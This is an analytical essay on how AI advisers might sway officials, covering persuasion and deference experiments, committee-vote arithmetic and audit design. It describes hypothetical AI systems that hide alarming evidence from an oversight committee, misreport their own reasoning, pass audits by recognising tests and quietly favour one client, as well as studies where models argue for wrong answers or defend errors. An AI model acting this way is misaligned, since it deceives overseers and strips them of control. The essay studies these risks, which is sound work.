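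State legislators' offices answered emails written by GPT-3, an early language model, almost as often as emails written by people. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 32,000 emails on six issues to more than 7,000 state legislators, according to The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*. Undergraduates wrote half of the emails and GPT-3 wrote the rest. Kreps and Kriner report in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that legislators answered both kinds about equally often on three issues. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, they answered GPT-3's emails at rates only 4% lower. These replies don't show that the emails changed any votes, and an office may reply without the legislator seeing the email.

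Some politicians now turn to chatbots themselves. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots, mostly Anthropic's Claude, to organise his thoughts. Few lobbyists get that much of a minister's time. Marsh (2026), in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, contrasts this with the ministry's statement, in reply to a freedom of information request, that Wildberger had not used chatbots in his role as minister.

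Marsh's organisation, AlgorithmWatch, also tested chatbots with the kind of prompts officials might write. One prompt repeatedly asked for an evidence-based answer and named the politician who would receive it. Replacing a centre-left politician with a centre-right one reversed which policy the chatbot said the evidence "most strongly supports". Not every such change had this effect. The chatbots were probably adapting to the supposed reader rather than pursuing an aim of their own. But an official who passed on the answer would give the minister a distorted summary of the evidence, perhaps without knowing it.

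### Do officials change their minds?

The best evidence on heads of government comes from Brazil, where mayors have a lot of power over local policy. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments run there with a national association of municipalities.

In the first experiment, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would help in their own municipality. They could then give up lottery tickets for a trip to the United States to find out what a real study of such a programme had shown. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Those who saw a result moved their estimates towards it, and moved them further if the study was large. About a quarter didn't change their estimates. Hjort and colleagues found little sign that officials favoured results that confirmed what they already thought.

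The second experiment tested whether research findings could change local policy. At a convention attended by 1,818 mayors, the researchers invited 881 at random to a 45-minute talk about studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Of those invited, 37.9% came, more than 20 times the rate at which voters reply to campaign texts. The researchers asked local officials 15 to 24 months later whether their municipality was sending the letters. About 32% of municipalities in the control group were, and attending the talk raised that figure by 10 percentage points. Averaged over all invited mayors, the increase is 0.379 × 10, or about 3.8 points.

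A single talk had a lasting effect on what governments did, but reminder letters are cheap and hardly anyone objects to them. An organisation the mayors trusted also backed the talk, and Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without the evidence might have worked as well. An AI company asking to automate its own oversight would meet more resistance. The experiment is therefore most informative about advisers who already have officials' trust and suggest something easy.

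Vivalt and Coville used workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank to study how well policymakers weigh evidence. The policymakers were mostly programme officers and mid-level staff. Before seeing any results, they expected larger benefits from development programmes than researchers did and were more confident in their expectations, although they knew the programmes less well.

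Statistics has a rule for how far a new study should change an estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study's result − old estimate), where k = V / (V + S).

V is the variance of the old belief (its uncertainty) and S is the variance of the study's result. Suppose an official thinks a programme raises school attendance by 3 points, with a standard deviation of 1, and then sees a small study that found 9 points, with a standard deviation of 3. Then k = 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1, and the estimate should rise only to 3.6. An official who ignored the study's imprecision and gave it the same weight as their own belief would have k = 0.5 and raise the estimate to 6.

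The officials made this mistake, though less severely. They responded too little to differences in precision and more to good news than to bad. Vivalt and Coville calculate that the two biases together could make people expect almost 10% more from a programme than they would if they followed the rule. People also ended up too confident, with 95% intervals 31% narrower than they should have been. Researchers were no less biased than policymakers.

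An AI could exploit these biases without saying anything false by selecting small studies with impressive results to show an official. However, the people tested were volunteers, and only 162 of the 526 eligible at the main workshops completed the survey. They also had no critic present to point out that a study was small. Their judgements came closer to the rule when they saw the sample size instead of a confidence interval, so a careful member of staff could reduce the bias by presenting results that way.

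### AI persuasion of professionals

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned sitting officials, senior experts or managers to an AI persuader and measured how much their views changed. The large studies of 2025 and 2026 recruited members of the public. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for example, began with 12,988 people from Prolific, who gave their views on either a $15 minimum wage or college tuition for illegal immigrants.

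The closest thing to a test on professionals is a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants, described in Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*. The consultants used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment, and the researchers logged 4,339 prompts. When the consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 tended to defend it, even when it was wrong. It first offered more statistics, then apologies and flattery, and finally a wider mix of appeals that resembled a sales pitch. Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026) gives the study's sample as 244 consultants, and the 72 appear to be those who tried to check the AI's work.

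This analysis of the conversations has no control group and doesn't measure how many consultants gave in, so it is better evidence about GPT-4's behavior than about theirs. Stephen Downes, who writes about online education, adds that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the business problem may have had no correct answer, in which case it was reasonable for GPT-4 to defend its recommendation. Still, the consultants questioned GPT-4 as an overseer is supposed to, and it responded with more persuasion instead of a neutral check. A committee that asks Agent-5 whether it is safe should expect a similar response.

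### The arithmetic of a ten-member committee

The Oversight Committee needs six votes out of ten to keep using Agent-4. If members vote independently, raising each one's chance of voting to continue from 50% to 60% lifts the motion's chance from 38% to 63%. Both figures come from adding up, for every number of votes k from 6 to 10,

C(10, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ,

where p is each member's chance of voting to continue and C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of ten.

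The experiments measure agreement scores, and a 10-point rise in someone's score isn't the same as a 10-point rise in p, their chance of voting yes. Suppose each member votes to continue if they rate the idea above 50 out of 100. If all ten members are at 45, a 10-point shift turns a unanimous no into a unanimous yes. If five are at 15 and five at 85, the same shift changes no votes. If their ratings follow a bell curve around 50 with a standard deviation of 25, the shift raises each member's chance of voting yes from 50% to about 66%, and the motion's chance of passing from 38% to 76%.

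So the same laboratory effect could change the outcome of the vote or leave it the same. Members who have argued about Agent-4 for weeks are probably closer to the divided case than paid volunteers would be, which suggests the effect on them would be smaller than the bell curve implies.

Members also don't vote independently, because they read the same reports and some follow others. The table shows how much this matters. In the rows with shared news, good and bad news about Agent-4 are equally likely at first, and each member votes to continue with probability 0.8 after good news and 0.2 after bad news.

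| How members vote | Chance of passing | What the AI does | New chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, 50% each | 38% | Raises everyone to 60% | 63% |
| Independently, 50% each | 38% | Wins two members completely | 64% |
| Two members always copy the chair, the rest are independent | 42% | Wins the chair completely | 77% |
| All react to the same news | 49% | Adds 10 points to everyone's chance, whatever the news | 52% |
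| All react to the same news | 49% | Raises the chance of good news to 75% | 73% |

Fully persuading two members of a ten-person committee is as useful as slightly shifting the views of all ten, and persuading one respected chair is more useful than either. An AI that knew which members the others listened to could focus on those members, as good lobbyists do.

When all committee members react to the same news, arguing with them one at a time achieves almost nothing, because the committee is usually close to agreement either way. Changing the news they receive has a large effect. This fits the scenario, in which Agent-5 keeps alarming findings from reaching the Committee.

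Open deliberation could make decision-makers harder or easier for an AI to persuade. One member can expose a weak argument to the others, and members can discover that the AI has told them different things. Vivalt and Coville cite work by Banuri and colleagues in which deliberation made policy professionals better at interpreting evidence. But a member whom the AI has convinced will also argue its case to the others, who may be less suspicious of a colleague than of a machine. A fair hearing doesn't guarantee a safe decision either. In AI 2027, the Committee holds one before it votes to keep using Agent-4.

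### A chief executive with a secretly loyal AI

The AI could also be pursuing a person's aims. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) is a variation on *AI 2027* in which alignment works, so the AIs have the goals their makers give them, but nobody can reliably check those goals. OpenBrain's chief executive fears that the government will push him aside, so in August 2027 he uses an unmonitored copy of Agent-3 to make the company's future models secretly loyal to him.

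Much of what follows in the scenario is persuasion of a few people. When some members of the Oversight Committee consider grabbing more power over Agent-4, it talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. Agent-5 and the Committee then lobby the government to combine all American computing power in one project, which sidelines the competing AIs. Agent-5 writes the chief executive's speeches and posts and advises him on his appearance. It does the same for every ambitious politician, but it gives the chief executive and his allies more help and quietly sabotages his rivals at crucial moments. It also adjusts social media feeds in his favour.

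In one scenario, a chief executive's ally wins the presidency in 2028 and makes him a special adviser. The chief executive gradually replaces the President's other advisers with his own loyalists, until foreign diplomats negotiate with him first and the President only shakes hands. He never has to win an election. Estimates within the AI Futures Project range from 2% to 20% for the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, assuming that AI itself doesn't take over.

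Readers' comments on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* raise good doubts. One commenter guessed, with low confidence, that such subtle manipulation could multiply the odds of success by at most ten. They compared Agent-5's influence to TikTok's a few years earlier, and didn't think TikTok could ever have put a much more pro-Chinese candidate in power. A bigger push would be obvious to the people losing, and the AI would then need a huge cover-up.

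Whether a factor of 10 is enough depends on the chief executive's chance of success without the AI's secret help. A chance of 1 in 1,000 would rise to about 1 in 100, and a chance of 10% to about 53%. Kastner replied that the chief executive starts with power and prestige and can take credit for the benefits Agent-5 brings. The commenter answered that a 10% chance without any secret loyalty would be alarming by itself, and that the secret loyalty would then be a distraction.

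Small advantages can also accumulate. Suppose the chief executive's rise depends on winning a series of contests, such as getting a law passed or a rival dismissed, and the AI raises his chance in each from 50% to 60%. If he must win them all, the AI's help multiplies his overall chance by 1.2 per contest, so a tenfold increase takes about 13 contests. That is a lot to win without a loss, but he would need less luck if he could survive a few defeats.

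The commenter became more sympathetic after another reader pointed out that *AI 2027* rates Agent-5 as "wildly superhuman" at politics by December 2027, and thought that with such skills the plan was more likely than not to work. Another reply compared Agent-5 to a million robot soldiers, who could beat an army without being individually better than a human expert. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a million soldiers can fight in many places at once, while a president has a limited number of advisers and limited time.

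Another commenter said there is plenty of research on nudging large groups of people, but saw no evidence that AI can get particular individuals to do particular things. The persuasion experiments don't provide that evidence, because they report averages. If the chief executive can't persuade an adviser, his best option is to replace the adviser, which requires influencing only the President.

### Unequal access to AI strategists

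Kastner's plot depends on one person getting better political advice than everyone else. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) treats such exclusive access as one of three main ways AI could help a small group seize power. A few company executives or officials might keep the best systems to themselves, citing security or productivity, and use them for propaganda, strategy and finding legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. Forethought adds that this access makes the other two dangers worse. For example, a head of state could ask the AI which systems would obey him in a coup, and a chief executive could give AI systems hidden loyalties that nobody else could detect.

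The same inequality appears in *AI 2027* without anyone planning a coup. At first only the most senior officials can use Agent-5, while a wider group gets smaller programs that Agent-5 has designed. Senior officials who refuse to use Agent-5 become known as luddites or dinosaurs and lose out to their rivals, so Agent-5 doesn't have to persuade them. If half of a group of ten refuse, and 30% of the remaining refusers lose their posts to users each year, fewer than two refusers will be left after three years. An official who distrusts Agent-5 therefore has a strong career reason to use it anyway.

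Forethought recommends giving several independent parties access to the most capable systems. This would narrow the gap between rivals as long as the AI served them all equally well. In Kastner's story, Agent-5 advises everyone but favours one client, whose rivals could easily mistake slightly worse advice for bad luck.

Officials could look for favouritism as AlgorithmWatch did, by asking the same question under different names and comparing the answers. That would catch a system that doesn't hide its favouritism, but Kastner's Agent-5 recognises tests and passes them, and when rival companies demand an audit it fools their weaker AIs too. Forethought also advises governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which would let officials compare advice from systems that don't share a hidden loyalty. This protection lasts only while the suppliers remain independent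 and roughly equal. In Kastner's story, the chief executive and Agent-5 shut down the competing projects before the AI spreads through government.

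## Influence through reliance on AI advice

Kastner's Agent-5 helps one client by giving that client's rivals slightly worse advice, without having to win an argument with any of them. An adviser can influence anyone this way once they develop advisory dependence, meaning they rely on it so heavily that they adopt its recommendations without checking them independently.

### How an adviser steers without arguing

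Suppose a minister asks an AI how the government should oversee AI companies. The AI suggests three options: doing nothing, an annual review, or a permanent inspectorate costing £300 million a year. Most ministers would probably pick the review. The first page of the AI's briefing describes a foreign inspectorate that delayed a useful medicine, and an appendix mentions one that caught a dangerous fault. The AI then drafts the regulation, which defines a "review" as reading a report that the company writes about itself. The AI never mentions that an outside laboratory could test the models for a tenth of the inspectorate's cost.

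Every sentence in that briefing could be true. The minister can reject a bad argument, but can't choose an option that nobody mentioned.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that trusting the AI will usually be in the interest of an official who relies on its advice, and the danger is that the official won't notice the one recommendation that is wrong. The paper therefore argues that it is a mistake to picture AI persuasion as a salesman's pitch. The AI may also filter and summarise what the official reads, and if the official asks for evidence against a claim, it can supply the weakest. Because aides and think tanks use the same AI, several sources may seem to confirm a claim when they all trace back to it.

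### Weight on advice

Psychologists who study advice often ask people for an estimate, show them an adviser's estimate, and let them revise their own. They then calculate

weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

The weight on advice is 0 if the person ignored the advice and 1 if they adopted it fully. Suppose an official expects a flood barrier to cost £200 million, the AI's estimate is £300 million, and the official settles on £260 million. The weight on advice is then (260 − 200) / (300 − 200), or 0.6.

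Giving advice a high weight can be right. If the official and the adviser are both unbiased and their errors are independent, the best weight on the advice is V / (V + S), as in the rule for learning from new studies. Here V is the variance of the official's errors and S is the variance of the adviser's. If the official's errors are typically twice as large as the AI's, V is four times S and the best weight is 0.8, so the official should have settled on £280 million.

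But the same weight applies to any hidden bias. If the AI secretly adds £20 million to its figure, an official who gives that figure a weight of 0.8 will make an estimate that is £16 million too high. As the AI becomes more accurate, its advice deserves more weight, so any bias distorts the official's estimate more.

The measure only works if people make an estimate before they hear the advice. An official who gets the question, the figures and the draft answer from the AI has no initial estimate, so nobody can calculate the weight where dependence is greatest.

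### How small biases add up

Suppose a minister settles 400 spending questions a year and adopts the AI's figure each time. Honest advice misses the right figure by about £1 million, too high as often as too low. Most of these errors cancel out, so the yearly total is off by only about £1 million × √400, or £20 million. Suppose the AI also adds £0.2 million each time in favour of one programme. That is a fifth of the normal error, so nobody would notice it in a single decision. But because the additions all favour the same programme, they don't cancel out, and over the year they add up to £80 million.

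An auditor who later learned the right figure for every decision would need ((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.2)², or 196, decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual 5% significance threshold. By then, the AI would have moved about £39 million. In most policy areas, nobody ever learns the right figure, so an auditor could not run this test.

Unlike a biased human adviser, an AI can bring the same bias to every office that uses it. *Playing with the dials of belief* considers a well-meant change that makes assistants more soothing in political conversations. The change might reduce anger about policing but not about taxes, depending on which complaints were labeled abusive in the training data. People outside AI companies can see little of how such settings are chosen or how often they change.

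### Following wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated tool even when it is wrong, or to miss a problem because the tool didn't flag it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, describe something broader that they call cognitive surrender, in which a person accepts the AI's answer with little or no thought of their own. Someone who uses a calculator, by contrast, hands over one task but still does the reasoning.

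The researchers used seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

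People who worked alone solved 46% of the puzzles. People with access to the AI solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. They consulted it on about half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They were more confident than people who worked alone (77% versus 65%), although about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

The 80% figure overstates the AI's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. A better measure is the fall in accuracy, which was 14.3 percentage points when the advice was wrong. That is an average across all participants, who consulted the AI on 52.8% of those puzzles. If the AI had no effect on people who didn't consult it, accuracy among those who did fell by 14.3 / 0.528, or about 27 points.

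In another experiment, researchers paid some participants for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group, and followed slightly more of its right ones. The incentives and quick feedback therefore made participants better at telling good advice from bad, though they still followed most of the bad advice. Officials have strong incentives, but they may wait years to find out whether a policy worked.

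A careful official sometimes needs to say "I don't know" and ask for more evidence. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, 2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They picked details that the AI almost always got wrong. The table shows the results of their third study, in which some participants gained or lost money depending on their answers.

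| | Said "I don't know" | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% |

In another of the five studies, access to the AI raised people's confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. When the advice appeared automatically, "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1%.

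Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants had little way of knowing that, and someone who has found chatbots reliable on other subjects could reasonably expect them to be right about films. The experiment is better evidence that people don't notice when they ask an AI about a subject on which it is unreliable. The AI doesn't help them notice, since it "speaks with confidence, carries few markers of doubt", as Shaw told Wharton Executive Education (2026).

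### Biased advice on political questions

People may hold on more firmly to their political values than to their answers on puzzles and film trivia, which have right answers. For *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 299 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans. Each played a mayor who had to divide leftover funds among four services. They submitted a first budget to GPT-3.5, discussed its feedback, and then submitted a final one. The researchers had made the model liberal, conservative or neutral without telling the participants.

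The table shows the average change in each service's share of the budget, in percentage points, for people whose model leaned the opposite way.

| Service | Democrats with a conservative model | Republicans with a liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |

Some of these shifts weren't clearly different from those of people who used the neutral model, but the shifts in education were clearly different for both parties. The conversations were short, averaging about five exchanges.

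The biased models used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but differed in emphasis, with the conservative model focusing on safety and the liberal one on fairness. About 54% of people who used a biased model noticed the bias. They seem to have been swayed as much as those who didn't, though the study may have been too small to detect a modest protective effect. In a separate task on obscure policies, even the neutral model moved members of both parties towards the liberal side on some questions, so an AI adviser may steer officials even without instructions to do so.

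An AI can also influence people by helping them write. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues at Cornell ran two experiments with 2,582 people, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. Participants wrote a short essay on a subject such as standardised testing or the death penalty. As some of them typed, an AI suggested phrases of about 24 words that favoured one side, and they could press a key to accept each one.

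Their opinions moved almost half a point towards the AI's side on a five-point scale. This was true even of the 30% or so who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect. About three-quarters called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In the second experiment, telling people about the bias made no difference, either beforehand or afterwards.

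The researchers measured only short-term effects, and opinion changes caused by conversation fade over months. But a biased assistant's influence on a speech or regulation remains in the published text.

### From useful help to routine acceptance

Dependence usually begins with useful help, such as correct answers to the puzzles. Accepting good advice is sensible, and checking all of it would use up most of the time it saves.

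As relying on AI advice becomes a habit, people check it less. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude. When Claude produced a finished item, such as a document or a program, users gave more detailed instructions but were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to notice missing context. Anthropic points out that they may have checked the work elsewhere. If they didn't, officials are least likely to question AI advice when it comes as a polished draft memo.

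People's reports of their own checking are weak evidence of how much they rely on AI advice. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), a survey of 153 frequent chatbot users, 67% said they verify what chatbots tell them. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but some still relied too heavily on the chatbot. A few checked its answers by asking the same chatbot.

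People who rely on AI advice for long enough may lose the ability to check it. Shaw and Nave cite research in which doctors who had relied on AI during endoscopies became worse at diagnosis without it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and what they learned from them. Calculators and search engines saved time without this loss, which fits the distinction between handing over a task and handing over the reasoning. Nobody seems to have followed officials for long enough to see whether they lose skills in the same way.

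In the last step, officials in *AI 2027* almost always accept Agent-5's recommendations by mid-2028. The closest real evidence is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used AI to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The four researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user left moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude.

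Severe cases of each kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Moderate or severe cases were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%). In some cases, users sent romantic messages exactly as Claude had written them and then came back for further instructions, and a few later regretted it.

Users rated these conversations more highly than average, so a company that trains its AI on user approval could encourage dependence without meaning to. Moderate and severe cases became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of people giving feedback may have changed.

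These figures are probably weak evidence about officials, because Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single conversations. A minister who asks for a recommendation every morning and always follows it might look unremarkable in each one.

### Officials who already use AI advice

Officials already use AI in their work, though the public record mostly shows access rather than influence. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* reports that in January 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. He planned to give AI systems "all appropriate data" from military computers. The essay also quotes a senior US Army general saying that he and "Chat" had become "really close lately", and adds that many legislative staff use AI to summarise bills and prepare for debates. Sharma and colleagues note that British members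 of parliament appear to use it to write speeches.

According to a reader's comment on the essay, British police argued for barring Israeli fans from a football match by citing an earlier visit by their team that an AI had made up. The local police chief left his post over the affair. An honest mistake like this is easier to expose than a careful bias, since anyone could look up whether the earlier match took place.

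None of these examples shows how much weight officials give to AI advice or how often they reject it. A government could find out cheaply by having officials record their own view before they ask the AI.

### Persuasion or deference?

The title of *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* started a dispute in the comments. One commenter compared AIs to human technical advisers and said that such advisers haven't ruined any democracies. The post's writer replied that human advisers can reach only a few decision-makers, who still do most of the thinking about whether the adviser is right. An AI that advises everyone and summarises what they read would remove both limits, and it might not need to be especially persuasive.

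The commenter then agreed that officials would be strongly tempted to defer to an AI as capable as Agent-4 or Agent-5 on every question of strategy. But the commenter saw this as deference to competence and thought it odd to classify it as persuasion, since it hardly depends on persuasive skill. By the end, they disagreed mainly about what to call the problem.

Whether the danger is called persuasion or deference affects which evidence is relevant. If it is persuasion, the contests between AI and human debaters and canvassers are central, and it would be reassuring if AI's results in them levelled off. If it is deference, a plateau would offer little reassurance, because an adviser gains influence by being right. The relevant evidence would be how often people reject wrong advice and whether they can still check the advice they get.

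Deference also makes the AI's goals more important. Patients are usually right to defer to surgeons. If an AI adviser shared an official's aims, relying on it heavily might be an improvement, at least while its judgement was better than the official's. On this view, tests of whether a model is honest and loyal matter more than tests of how well it argues.

The experiments suggest that deference alone can have large effects. When GPT-4o gave a wrong answer with a brief explanation, the accuracy of people who consulted it fell by about 27 points. In one of the film studies, the wrong answers were written in advance and could not be adapted to participants' responses. Persuasion probably matters more when people start to doubt the advice, as when Boston Consulting Group consultants questioned GPT-4 and it argued back. An adviser that people defer to, and that can also persuade them when they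 doubt it, would be harder to resist than either kind of experiment implies.

### Safeguards and their limits

Warnings seem to offer little protection, since they failed with the writing assistants. A better habit is to form a view before consulting the AI. Mor Naaman, one of the Cornell researchers, told Science News that he asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts. If officials did the same, a government could also measure their weight on advice. But this is slow, and it works only if the official has some information that didn't come from the AI.

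Officials could also ask a second model to check the first. If each model misses a fifth of biased briefings and their mistakes are independent, only 4% get past both. If both miss the same briefings, 20% still get through, so asking the same chatbot twice achieves little. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* adds that a second AI may never see the evidence that would expose the first, even if the two don't collude. Even if the models disagree, that might not help, because officials could dismiss the disagreement as a glitch or trust whichever AI they liked more.

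The same writer suggests preventing copies of an AI from sharing a large memory across government, so that they can't easily coordinate. The copies might still coordinate through shared documents, and they would have the same bias even if they didn't.

Auditors could look for patterns in logs of an AI's recommendations, but the logs don't record what it left out. Somebody has to work through the question without the AI to find that. Suppose independent staff redo one in 20 of the spending decisions in the earlier example, chosen at random after the AI has given its advice. If the staff's errors are as large as the AI's, detecting the £0.2 million bias takes about 390 comparisons, drawn from 7,800 decisions. Twenty ministers would make that many decisions in a year, so a government could do this, provided the staff don't consult the same AI.

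Such an audit would miss an AI that gave honest advice on ordinary questions but biased advice on a few important ones, such as whether to renew its own contract. For those decisions, officials would need staff who can still work out the answer themselves. The research on doctors and students suggests that people lose this ability unless they keep practising.

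## Deceptive persuasion in experiments and strategy games

An adviser that is honest on ordinary questions but biased on a few important ones deceives the people it advises, even if everything it says is true. Suppose a man is selling a house with a damp cellar. He could say that the cellar is dry (a false claim) or talk only about the new roof (misleading selection). He could praise the house online while posing as a neighbour (false identity). Or he could recommend a surveyor without mentioning that he picked one who never checks cellars (a hidden motive).

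Agent-5 uses all of these except false identity, since the officials it advises know that they are talking to an AI.

| Kind of deception | What Agent-5 does in *AI 2027* |
|---|---|
| False claims | Builds a tool that wrongly reports its thoughts as harmless |
| Misleading selection | Keeps alarming evidence from the Oversight Committee and plays down arguments against its interests |
| False identity | Almost nothing |
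| Hidden motive | Works to make the world safe for Agent-4 while appearing to serve OpenBrain |

False claims carry the most risk for the deceiver, because someone may check them and they have to agree with one another. In the slowdown ending, the safety team catches Agent-4 through contradictions in its claims. After the Committee locks the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate, researchers isolate versions from earlier weeks and ask each the same questions about its work. The copies all claim that the work is too complicated for humans, but they contradict one another under further questioning. Misleading selection is safer, since an adviser who leaves something out has no false claims to keep consistent.

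### Steering people to wrong answers

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) directly tested persuasion with false claims. They recruited 1,242 people online, and 888 of them took a quiz of ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some quiz-takers worked alone, while others chatted with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz-takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for successful persuasion. Quiz-takers knew that their partner might be a human or an AI and might give bad advice.

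People who worked alone got 70.2% of the answers right. The table shows how the persuaders changed that.

| Persuader | Accuracy when it argued for the right answer | Accuracy when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude's lies lowered accuracy by 15.1 percentage points, about twice as much as the human persuaders' lies did. That is a net loss of roughly one in five of the answers people would have got right alone (15.1 / 70.2). Claude also corrected about two in five of the answers they would have got wrong (12.2 / 29.8), so people still seem to have been easier to persuade of the truth.

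On the first question, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed human persuaders, but this gap narrowed by about one point with each question. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. People also became warier of Claude after it had argued for a wrong answer and they had stayed at least 80% confident in the right one. They followed it on 72.6% of questions before that and 60.5% afterwards.

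That drop is larger than it looks, because the software chose the persuader's side at random and someone who ignored the persuader would still agree with it about half the time. Measured against that baseline, Claude's influence fell from about 23 points to about 10. People who caught a human persuader in the same way did not become noticeably warier.

Liu and colleagues also examined why Claude did better. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with the humans' 14, which fits the evidence that AI persuades partly by writing more. It also used more absolute words, such as "completely" and "totally", and this explained part of its lead. The team treats that result cautiously because counting words ignores how they are used.

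In a second experiment, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 lowered accuracy by 17.5 points when it argued for wrong answers. It was better than the first experiment's human persuaders at deceiving people, but not clearly better at persuading them of the truth. This comparison is weaker than the one with Claude because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two experiments.

The human persuaders were ordinary online workers, so the experiments don't show that AI deceives better than a professional swindler. The rules also banned web searches, which would have quickly exposed most of the lies. A minister's staff can check facts, but they can't find out an adviser's intentions by looking them up.

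### Invented identities on Reddit

The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes how Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written arguments on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they replied to 1,061 posts and counted the "deltas" that members award to replies that change their view.

For each post, AI models wrote 16 possible replies, and another model picked the best one in a knockout tournament. Most of the replies came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, so Linch's description of the persuader as GPT-4o is incomplete. A researcher reviewed each reply before an account posted it.

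The system had three versions. A generic one saw only the post. A personalised one also received the member's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which an AI had guessed from their past comments. The third was a GPT-4o model trained on replies that had earned deltas.

| Version | Replies that earned a delta, with 95% interval | Share of experienced members it beat |
|---|---|---|
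| Generic | 17% (12 to 23) | 96.5% |
| Personalised | 18% (13 to 25) | 98.2% |
| Trained on successful replies | 9% (5 to 14) | 75.4% |
| Human members | 3% (2 to 3) | – |

Experienced members are those who had already earned at least 30 deltas. The comparison with them is fairer than the one with all human replies, many of which were probably hasty. Personal data again made no detectable difference.

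The researchers discarded more than half of the posts because they had later been deleted, which left 478. If members were more likely to delete a post when nobody had convinced them, the success rates are too high, though the deletions would also affect the human figures.

Besides the rape victim and the trauma counsellor, the AI accounts posed as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Such identities can be persuasive because readers give weight to personal experience and can't check it. But the experiment doesn't show how much they helped, because the researchers didn't compare replies that used a false identity with similar replies that didn't.

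The researchers never published the study, because of how they had treated the forum's members. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. Nobody had asked members for consent, and the forum bans AI-written comments. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the university's ethics committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to follow Reddit's rules. The lead researcher left the university and then began the study anyway.

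The university issued a formal warning but at first declined to block publication, arguing that the findings were important and the risks minimal. Reddit then considered legal action, and the university told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The researchers apologised. Nobody has shown that their data were wrong, but the figures come from a short draft that never went through the checks of a full publication.

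### A week of texting with a scammer

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger befriends the victim by text for weeks and then steers them into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations. In one operation in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on finding and befriending victims, and most of what they wrote was harmless chat.

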